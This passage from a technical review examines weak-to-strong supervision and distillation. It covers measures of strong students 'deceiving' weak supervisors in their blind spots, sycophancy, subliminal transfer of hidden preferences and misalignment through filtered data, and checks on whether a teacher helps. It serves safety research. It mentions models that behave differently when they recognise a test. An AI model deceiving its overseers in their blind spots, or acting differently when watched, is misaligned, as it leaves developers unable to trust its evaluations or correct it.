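On reward modelling, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. The pattern was similar for preference tuning and for Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. It also appeared in a small honesty test in which the models were supposed to decline unanswerable questions.

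A student can get a high score without exploiting gaps in its teacher's abilities. Suppose that 1,000 test cases include 300 that only the strong model can answer correctly, and that the student initially gets 270 of these and 430 of the others right. If the second goal makes a random 10% of the correct answers wrong in each group, the student loses 27 and 43. The score is 27/70 = 0.39, even though correct answers were equally likely to become wrong in both groups.

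Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster across models than the share of cases known only to the strong model. They conclude that stronger students are more prone to deceive. But that share is too low a baseline for the score. In the example, the share is 0.30, while random damage would produce a score of 0.39, because the student is more often right on cases that the strong model knows.

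A simpler explanation for errors in the teacher's blind spots is that the teacher's labels teach the student little there. In one test case, a user asks how to steal electricity. The strong model gave the harmless response a probability of 0.99 after training on clean labels, but only 0.53 after training on the weak teacher's labels. Adding the helpfulness data lowered this to 0.30. The student had barely favored the harmless response before that data was added, so a small push was enough to change its preference.

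This could also explain why deception scores did not improve when Yang and colleagues trained students only on correct labels that the teacher was confident about. This filtering removes every example from the teacher's blind spots, leaving nothing there to counteract the helpfulness data. Adding an intermediate-sized model between teacher and student lowered the scores but did not eliminate the problem.

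Without a second goal, most reward-modelling students recognized harmless responses better than their teachers did. In preference tuning, students of the two smallest teachers did worse than those teachers. The experiments therefore show that harmlessness can improve under weak supervision. They also show that a competing goal can undo this improvement, partly in cases where the teacher can help least, but not that the student knows which cases those are.

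### Confident errors and the student's variance

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't require a strong model trained on clean labels. The measure, called "blind-spot deception", is the share of the student's errors in which the student is confident and the teacher is unsure. At the paper's main threshold, an error counts if the student gives the correct response a probability below 0.25 and the teacher gives it a probability between 0.25 and 0.75.

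| Student's probability for the correct response | Teacher's probability | Does the error count? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | no, the teacher is confidently wrong too |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | no, the student isn't confident |

This definition doesn't refer to motive, so a student that learned a bad rule from noisy labels would score just as high as one that was hiding something. Osooli and colleagues accept this and describe the measure as a way to find risky cases, not as proof of strategic intent.

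The study used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to teach an 8-billion-parameter one which responses were safer. Each model learned either by fine-tuning on preferred responses or by reinforcement learning. The last column is the broader deception measure minus the blind-spot measure. It gives the share of the student's errors in which both models are confidently wrong.

| Dataset | Teacher's training | Student's training | Student's variance | Blind-spot errors | Errors with both confident |
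|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fine-tuning | fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fine-tuning | reinforcement | 0.016 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | reinforcement | fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | reinforcement | reinforcement | 0.088 | 45.7% | 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF | fine-tuning | fine-tuning | 0.025 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| HH-RLHF | fine-tuning | reinforcement | 0.041 | 16.2% | 7.6% |
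| HH-RLHF | reinforcement | fine-tuning | 0.025 | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| HH-RLHF | reinforcement | reinforcement | 0.050 | 7.3% | 22.7% |

The variance of the student's confidence predicted blind-spot errors better than the other quantities Osooli and colleagues compared, with a rank correlation of 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case. They suggest using this variance as an early warning, but they haven't tested whether reducing it helps.

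The correlation rests on only eight settings, and it partly follows from how the quantities are defined, because a student whose confidence always stays near 0.5 has low variance and can't be confidently wrong. Variance also doesn't measure where the errors fall. On HH-RLHF, the student with the highest variance made fewer blind-spot errors than the student with the second highest, but shared three times as many confident errors with its teacher.

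A more serious problem is that the students had hardly learned the task. They got 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs wrong, and guessing would get 50% wrong. Their average probability for the correct response was between 0.47 and 0.53 in every setting, so they were probably confidently right about as often as confidently wrong. These results are therefore weak evidence about capable students, and they show neither improvement nor inheritance of safe behaviour.

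### Telling the model who is judging it

A student might avoid a supervisor's consistent errors if it had a description of the supervisor. In evaluation-conditioned training, developers attach a description of the judge to every training example. When people later use the model, its prompt describes a better judge than any in training. Developers hope the model learns how the right response depends on the judge, so that it can avoid the training judges' flaws.

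Harris and colleagues tested this on political articles and on simple addition. In the first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on articles with a strong or moderate slant, either progressive or conservative. Each training prompt described the judge's slant. In the test, the prompts described the judge as unbiased, and the model wrote responses from opposite political perspectives. Another AI model graded how even-handed the responses were.

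In the second, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. Because s averages 1, a model that doesn't know s earns the same on average whether it is honest or agrees. If it knows s, it can average 1.125 by being honest when s is below 1 and agreeing when s is above 1. In the test, the description said that the judge gave no credit for false agreement, which was outside the training range.

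| Training | Even-handed political responses | Agreement with wrong sums (share of all answers) | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the judge | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random description | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct description | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

On politics, the correct description restored almost half of the even-handedness that the slanted articles had removed, but the model was still less even-handed than it would have been without any of this training. The AI grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected its grading.

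On addition, the correct description reduced sycophancy well below the original model's level in six of nine training runs, but the model remained sycophantic in the other three. Without a correct description, training left sycophancy almost unchanged.

Both experiments tested the method under unusually good conditions. The developers knew each judge's flaw and could describe it accurately, whereas human supervisors usually can't describe their own blind spots. The judges also differed, with half of those in the addition task rewarding honesty more than agreement and the political judges having opposing leanings. If every judge in training shares the same flaw, the model can't learn from the data to connect that flaw with the description, and it may carry the flaw over to the ideal judge.

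## Can a student pick up traits that its teacher's data do not show?

A student can pick up a preference, or a habit of giving harmful advice, from training data that contain no visible sign of either. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in July 2025. It differs from copying the systematic errors in weak labels because a person who checked every training example would find nothing wrong. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start as copies of one model, but traits can also pass from a small teacher to a larger student.

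### Numbers that carry a preference

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Tell a model in its prompt that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
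4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the prompt about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, and the model named cats 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% afterwards. A control student, whose teacher had no prompt about cats, named them 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't cause the preference. Results vary a lot between runs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 67.7% across six runs with the same model, with a 95% interval from 49% to 86%.

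The effect can also depend on small details of the setup. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student answered "wolves" 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

The feature of the data that carries the signal seems to differ between models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers across a teacher's responses sharply reduced transfer, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn independently at random, keeping only the teacher's number frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in one family of small models, Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in another, OLMo.

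The numbers contain information about the hidden prompt. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for a prompt that would make the teacher's numbers as predictable as possible. In 18 of 20 searches, the prompt they found named the right animal.

### Harmful behaviour

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students started from the original model and trained on either general requests or mathematics problems. When the teacher wrote the responses to the general requests, another AI model filtered out misaligned responses.

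The table shows how often students gave coherent but misaligned responses in the test. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

| Training prompts | Copying the teacher's text | On-policy distillation | Matching soft labels on the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 57.6% | 67.2% | 71.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 25.6% | 24.5% | 31.8% |

The mathematics results are smaller but more convincing, because a solution to a mathematics problem leaves little room for the subtly bad advice that a filter may miss in a response to a general request. In one test, the students trained on the dataset's own correct solutions and the teacher supplied only soft labels for each token, yet the students' rate was still 21.8%.

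Filtering didn't help in on-policy distillation either. Deleting the student's misaligned responses before each update left the final rate of misalignment about the same. The teacher's alignment mattered much more. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, the students became aligned again.

### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation. A model with two weights, u and v, that both start at 0 can illustrate it. Its tendency to name cats is 2u + v, and its tendency to write the number 7 is u − v.

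1. Training the teacher to prefer cats moves its weights in the direction that raises 2u + v fastest, say to u = 0.2 and v = 0.1. Its tendency to name cats is now 0.5. As a side effect, its tendency to write 7 has risen to 0.1.
2. The student starts from the same weights and trains only to match the teacher's 0.1 for the number 7. Gradient descent takes it to u = 0.05 and v = −0.05.
3. The student's tendency to name cats is now 2 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's.

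The student would also have moved towards cats if the side effect had been to write 7 less often, because its gain is proportional to the square of the overlap between the two directions, and a square can't be negative. Here the square is (2 × 1 + 1 × −1)² = 1.

Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be the matrix that gives each weight's effect on the outputs the student trains on. With squared loss, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, so its dot product with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. A small step towards the teacher's outputs on any data therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst leaves them no further away. Since Δ strengthened the trait, the student's step tends to strengthen it too.

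This guarantee doesn't hold if the student is a different model. Suppose its tendency to write 7 is v − u instead. Matching the teacher's 0.1 then gives u = −0.05 and v = 0.05, and the student's tendency to name cats falls to −0.05. The square is now a product of two different numbers, which can be positive or negative.

The proof assumes that the teacher and the student each take one small step from their shared starting point. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the proof does not show that the overlap stays positive throughout. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether it does, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to match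 the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

Across 100 runs, the students classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The direction that matched the teacher's extra outputs was almost at right angles to the direction that improved digit classification (average cosine 0.0075), but their overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. A weak alignment that persists over many steps is therefore enough to cause transfer, at least in these networks. A published countermeasure, which keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49.0%.

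Li and colleagues extended the theory to many steps. They showed that part of each update still has the form of a square, and they argue that the rest behaves like noise and averages out. In their digit experiment, accuracy was 75.2% with shared starting weights and 9.5% without them.

### A direction inside the model

For language models, Blank and colleagues propose a more specific explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations, and adding it changes the model's behaviour in a particular way. They measured how the prompt about cats shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's. As training progressed, the student's shift lined up more closely with the teacher's.

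In this account, the vector has two effects. It makes the model favour cats, and it slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways that are unrelated to cats and differ from model to model. Filtering removes every trace of the first effect from the data but leaves the second. The student can predict the numbers better if it learns the vector, and learning the vector also makes it favour cats.

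Several tests support this:

- Removing the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even with the prompt about cats still in place.
- Numbers from a model with the vector but without the prompt did transmit the preference.
- Undoing the student's shift along its learned direction removed more than half of its preference.
- Across 16 animals, traits transferred more when adding the vector directly had a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect and the trait didn't transfer.

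*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) provides further evidence that links between numbers and animals are specific to each model. Long and Paulo changed models' favourite animals without a teacher by training the models on random numbers and leaving chosen numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds.

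The steering-vector account is incomplete. The vector doesn't reproduce the full effect in Qwen, and Blank and colleagues found that it can't explain the digit experiment. Like Nief and colleagues, they also found that transfer disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. By changing how the student was trained, Hu and colleagues produced transfer in models that had previously shown none. One failed attempt at transfer is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

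### Transfer between different models

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that early experiments found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. Blank and colleagues got the same result. Training on numbers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher had almost no effect on a 14-billion-parameter student, which named cats 2.1% of the time, compared with 1.4% before training. Smaller Qwen students didn't acquire the preference for cats either, and no transfer occurred between Qwen and OLMo.

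In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, training data, size or architecture. They used many different settings to train thousands of students on number sequences. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student, and how much those students gained over their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain of those students (points) | Largest gain (points) |
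|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

All these results are far beyond chance, but transfer between different models is usually small. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

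The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Blank and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter student gained 0.7 points, which is close to the typical gain between Pythia models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues also searched many training settings for any sign of transfer, while Blank and colleagues report one result for each student size. Together, the results suggest that shared starting weights make transfer much stronger but are not required for it.

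### When the student is larger

Tang and colleagues' clearest results with larger students come from on-policy distillation. The student continued ordinary text, the teacher supplied soft labels, and a filter removed any text that mentioned the target animal. A teacher with 160 million parameters passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model they tried, up to 2.8 billion parameters. When the larger models were the teachers, the small model acquired little from any of them.

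Teachers built from a checkpoint after only 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps also passed the preference on to students from much later checkpoints. Teachers from later checkpoints had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it on to students from step 2,000. The ability to transmit a trait seems to develop before the ability to acquire one, so a weak teacher may still have considerable influence on a strong student.

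However, this transfer is less hidden than transfer through numbers. The text never mentions bears, but the teacher's soft labels give "bear" and related words a higher probability than usual. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model. A developer could therefore detect much of this signal by inspecting the teacher's probabilities as well as the text.

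Ordinary text can also transfer traits between models. Hu and colleagues used an existing method to select examples from a real preference dataset by how well they agreed with a hidden prompt. Training on these examples made students sycophantic or misaligned, even when the student was a different model from the one used to select them.

### What this means for weak teachers

A student can inherit traits from a less capable teacher even when a check of the teacher's data finds no sign of them. The risk is probably highest when the teacher is an earlier checkpoint of the student or a separately fine-tuned copy of the same base model. A smaller, separately pretrained model, the usual teacher in weak-to-strong research, is less likely to pass on hidden traits through its written answers alone. Soft labels carry more risk than written answers. Using a small dataset offers little protection, since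 Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred distinct texts, each reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did.

Testing the student only for the teacher's known traits can also miss other traits the student picks up. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that in 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that prefers emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

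*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a test for developers who don't know which hidden trait to look for. They generate several datasets with one teacher, fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each, and look for a change in the weights that all the copies share. A hidden trait should affect every copy, while changes related to a particular task should differ between datasets. The method identified the trait in seven new tasks.

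## How can one predict whether a weak teacher will help or harm?

Neither a weak teacher's accuracy nor any amount of unlabelled data reliably predicts whether the teacher will help or harm a student. A developer needs some clean labels to find out, though sometimes only a few. Other signals, such as the teacher's confidence, are easier to obtain but can all be misleading.

A teacher's accuracy counts the errors a student inherits the same as the errors it filters out. In simulations by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to a student was 0.70 when the teachers' errors were unstructured, but only 0.34 when they were structured. How often real teachers make structured errors is an open question.

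### Two worlds with the same labels

Li and Cai also constructed an example in which unlabelled data can't settle whether a teacher helps. In taxi terms, suppose that a fare's difference from the average depends on whether it is night (u), a weekend (z) or raining (v). Each is +1 for yes and −1 for no, independently and with equal probability. The student fits its labels by least squares but has no information about rain. It can learn from either of two teachers:

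- **Teacher 1** predicts 2u + z + v, so its student learns 2u + z.
- **Teacher 2** predicts −2u + z − v, so its student learns −2u + z.

The true fare could be ½u + v, in which case rain raises fares, or −½u − v, in which case rain lowers them.

| | Rain raises fares | Rain lowers fares |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain over teacher 1 | −1 | 3 |

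If rain raises fares, teacher 1's rain term is correct and its error is 1.5u + z, which gives 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The student ignores rain, which adds 1 to its error. If rain lowers fares, teacher 1's rain term is off by 2, which adds 4 to its error, while ignoring rain still adds only 1 to the student's. For teacher 2, the two gains are swapped.

The trips, labels and students are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these to guess whether teacher 1's student will improve on teacher 1 must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

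### How many clean labels are enough?

The missing information can be very small. For a least-squares student, the gain is:

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (true answer × leftover)

The leftover is the part of the teacher's label that the student didn't fit, which is v for teacher 1. A developer can work out everything except the average on the right from unlabelled data. A developer who looks up one true fare and multiplies it by v gets 0.5 or 1.5 if rain raises fares, and −0.5 or −1.5 if it lowers them. One clean label is enough here because there are only two possible worlds and the recorded fares contain no random error.

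When the error is random, the number of clean labels needed grows with its variance, and detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many labels. Checking more teachers takes more labels only if their leftovers differ. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 labels were enough to check either two or 256 teachers with identical leftovers. When the leftovers were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for two teachers to 749 for 256.

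### Choosing among several teachers

A developer needs different information to choose between teachers. The two students in the example differ only in how they treat night trips, so the choice depends on the average of the true fare times u, and rain doesn't affect it. But rain does affect the best mixture of the teachers' labels, which is 5/8 from teacher 1 and 3/8 from teacher 2 if rain raises fares, and the reverse if it lowers them.

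The night effect is an unresolved direction, meaning a pattern on which the candidate students differ and whose relation to the truth is unknown. With m teachers there are at most m − 1 such directions, however large the student is. In the simulations, using n clean labels to choose a mixture added a squared error of roughly d/n times the noise variance, where d is the number of unresolved directions. With five teachers, a noise variance of 1 and 400 clean labels, the added error is about 0.01. Knowing exactly how the teachers were trained can resolve some directions without labels, but such knowledge is rarely realistic for language models.

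Weighting teachers by their accuracy can give the student a much larger error than another weighting would. Suppose teacher A has an inherited error of 1 and no filtered error, while teacher B has an inherited error of 0.01 and a filtered error of 9. If their errors are uncorrelated, the mixture with the most accurate labels gives A a weight of 0.9, and the student inherits an error of 0.81. The best mixture for the student gives B a weight of 0.99, and the student inherits an error of 0.01.

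These label counts, like Li and Cai's risk formula, don't apply to a fine-tuned language model. But any student still needs clean labels, because the unlabelled observations would be the same even if the truth were different.

### Misfit

Misfit is 1 in both rain scenarios, but the gain is −1 in one and 3 in the other. Misfit equals gain only if the part of the teacher's labels that the student doesn't reproduce is unrelated to the truth, and checking that requires clean labels.

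It is unclear even whether misfit should be large or small. Charikar and colleagues' theorem guarantees a larger gain when misfit is larger. By contrast, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* shows that, for squared loss, reducing the expected misfit can be enough to guarantee an improvement. It also gives a ridge regression example in which a sufficiently large student meets the condition for improvement even though its misfit stays above zero.

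### Agreement between teacher and student

If the student already gives the teacher's answer before training, the label seems more trustworthy. But two models can agree because they share a mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p and q, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

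shared error = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If the models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, they share an error on 0.5% of false claims. This rises to 2.3% at a correlation of 0.28, which is typical of one set of measurements, and can reach 5% at higher correlations.

A developer can find some shared errors without labels by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and also "61 is larger than 72", they share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, so the check misses the error. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, unlabelled answers can't certify more shared error than this check does.

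The check misses much of the false agreement between models. On three datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair agreed on was false, but the check could certify only 2% to 11%. Choosing models from different families didn't help much. It lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

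In on-policy distillation, a high overlap between the models' likely next tokens indicates that the student can follow the teacher, but this is useful only if the teacher is worth following.

### Overlap of errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. It is called CAPA:

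CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models pick the same option when each chooses according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept its accuracy but their mistakes were independent. For two models that are right 70% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Computing CAPA requires some clean labels, because chance agreement depends on accuracy.

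Unlike misfit, CAPA can be calculated before training. Goel and colleagues tested it on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Students improved more from their starting accuracy when they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation was only −0.35, so similarity explains about 12% of the variation that the accuracy difference leaves unexplained. The teachers were smaller than the students but more accurate on the tasks than the students were before training, averaging 79.2% against 75.1%.

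Some students seemed to learn things from their teachers that clean labels hadn't taught. Where the teacher was right and a student trained on clean labels was wrong, the weakly taught student was right 42.2% of the time. Part of this is probably chance, since a second student trained on clean labels would also be right in some of the cases the first got wrong.

Low similarity can mislead because it shows only that the models differ. A teacher that calls every green car a garbage truck makes mistakes that a good student doesn't, which lowers CAPA, but the student may learn those mistakes. Goel and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that dissimilarity causes the gains. If it does, the gains may shrink as models improve, because among the 130 models they compared, more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the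 same trend.

### Teacher confidence

Keeping only a teacher's most confident labels works if the teacher is less confident when it is wrong, which isn't always the case. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured confidence as the share of 50 repeated answers that matched. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of difficult science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, 28% of such answers were wrong. Higher confidence weakly predicted correctness in every setting, and GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but not the most accurate.

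*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested whether confidence can select useful training labels. It compared confidence with agreement between two weak teachers and with a "trust function", a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to predict whether the teacher's answer is correct. The table shows students' average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks.

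| Labels used for training | OLMo2-13B, taught by OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-14B, taught by Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random selection of teacher's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Teacher's most confident labels | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Labels on which two teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels chosen by trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Clean labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

For the OLMo2 student, selecting by confidence recovered 17.6% of the gain from clean labels, selecting by agreement recovered 39.2%, and selecting by the trust function recovered 95.9%. For the Qwen3 student, selecting by confidence or agreement did slightly worse than selecting at random.

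The trust function needs clean labels for training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues took them from a different benchmark with the same format, so the method can work when the target task has no clean labels but a similar task does. The method became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### The distillation loss

A falling distillation loss shows that the student is getting closer to the teacher, which isn't the same as getting better at the task. Take the taxi teacher that doesn't know the time of day, and suppose that true fares are s higher than it predicts at night and s lower by day. If a student that doesn't know the time either imitates it with a mean squared difference of 0.1, the student's loss and true error are:

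| Night effect s | Distillation loss | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 16.1 |

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. When the truth contained a factor that the teacher couldn't represent, strengthening that factor didn't change the student's training at any point, but it raised the student's true error. The damage grew with the complexity of the task, and making the student larger hardly reduced it.

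They also split the difference between true error and distillation loss into two parts. With squared error, and without the factor of ½ that they use, it is:

true error − distillation loss = teacher's error + 2 × average of (truth − teacher) × (teacher − student)

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the last term is zero and the student's true error equals the teacher's. Hara and Hino therefore recommend testing the teacher separately from distillation. If the loss is high and the teacher is good, a larger student may help. If the loss is low but the true error is high, the teacher has to improve.

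Their students learn only from the teacher and start with no knowledge of the missing factor. A pretrained student can sometimes supply what its teacher lacks, as in the earlier night surcharge example, but the distillation loss wouldn't show that either.

### Counting inherited mistakes

The most direct method is to compare the teacher, the taught student and an otherwise identical untaught student on cases with clean labels. The untaught student matters because two models often make the same mistake without one having learned it from the other.

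*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) made this comparison in particle physics. A jet is a spray of particles from a collision, and the models had to pick out the jets that came from top quarks. The table shows how many of about 200,000 other jets each student wrongly accepted. The first two students were better than their teacher, ParT, even when trained without it. The third had a stronger teacher.

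| Teacher and student | Student's mistakes where teacher is right | Student's mistakes where teacher is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParT and L-GATr-slim | 145 untaught, 71 taught | 331 untaught, 370 taught | 476 untaught, 441 taught |
| ParT and MIParT | 163 untaught, 87 taught | 330 untaught, 371 taught | 493 untaught, 458 taught |
| Fine-tuned ParT and L-GATr-slim | 258 untaught, 119 taught | 217 untaught, 237 taught | 475 untaught, 356 taught |

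In the first row, teaching removed 74 mistakes where the teacher was right and added 39 where it was wrong. The teacher, ParT, made about 510 mistakes. The taught student made 370 of the same mistakes, or 73%, but the untaught student made 331 of them, so the high overlap is not strong evidence of copying.

Teaching removed more mistakes than it added in all 30 pairs that Agarwal and colleagues tried. But the weak teacher's net reduction of 35 mistakes in the first row isn't much larger than the variation of about 20 between training runs. Clean labels made up 30% of the training loss, and a student without them would probably copy more of the teacher's mistakes.

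These figures are changes in group totals, in which corrected mistakes and new ones can cancel out. The next table avoids this by counting case by case for 1,000 invented cases.

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both students right | 590 | 115 | 705 |
| Mistake removed (only the untaught student is wrong) | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Mistake added (only the taught student is wrong) | 10 | 35 | 45 |
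| Both students wrong | 40 | 135 | 175 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

In one example with 1,000 test cases, the teacher is 70% accurate, the untaught student 75% and the taught student 78%. Teaching removed 75 mistakes and added 45. The teacher made 35 of the new mistakes too, so at most 35 came from it. If there are more than two possible answers, a mistake counts as inherited only if the student gives the teacher's wrong answer. Some of the 35 may be due to chance. Suppose a second untaught student, trained with a different random seed, got 10 of the 150 cases wrong that the teacher got wrong and the first untaught student got right. Then the teacher likely caused only about 25 of the new mistakes.

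The standard error of the net gain depends on how many cases changed. Here it is √(75 + 45) ≈ 11, so the 95% interval for the gain of 30 runs from about 9 to 51. With only 200 cases in the same proportions, the gain would be 6 and the interval would run from −4 to 16, so the developer couldn't tell whether the teacher had helped.

A student's overall accuracy can also improve while its accuracy on one kind of input falls sharply. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 photographs show green cars and that 30 of the inherited mistakes are among them. The untaught student might get 34 of the 40 right and the taught student only 4. Teaching would then lower accuracy on green cars from 85% to 10% while raising overall accuracy by three points.

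### A test plan

A developer can combine these checks as follows:

1. **Set aside a random test set.** Give clean labels to cases like those the student will meet in use, and keep them out of training. Use other clean labels to choose the mixing weight and the stopping time.
2. **Build a separate test set for each known blind spot.** A random sample may contain no examples of a rare kind of case. If one case in 1,000 is of that kind, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it entirely.
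3. **Train the comparison students.** Train taught and untaught students with the same settings and at least two random seeds each. If there are no clean labels for training, the untaught student is the pretrained model with a good prompt. If there are some, also train a student on those alone, because the teacher may add nothing to them.
4. **Count the mistakes removed and added on each test set.** Don't average the blind-spot sets into the main score.
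5. **Set limits in advance.** If accuracy falls too far on any blind-spot set, drop the teacher's labels for that kind of case or replace them with clean ones, even if the overall score has risen. Then repeat the test with new cases.

This plan can't detect a blind spot that nobody thought to test and that is too rare to appear in the random sample. A student that makes no mistakes on 300 cases of one kind could still have an error rate as high as 1% on cases of that kind. The plan also can't detect damage to abilities outside the test sets, hidden traits of the kind that subliminal learning transfers, or a student that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. If the people who write the clean labels share the teacher's blind spot, inherited mistakes will count as correct answers. Tasks where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one have no clean labels to test with.
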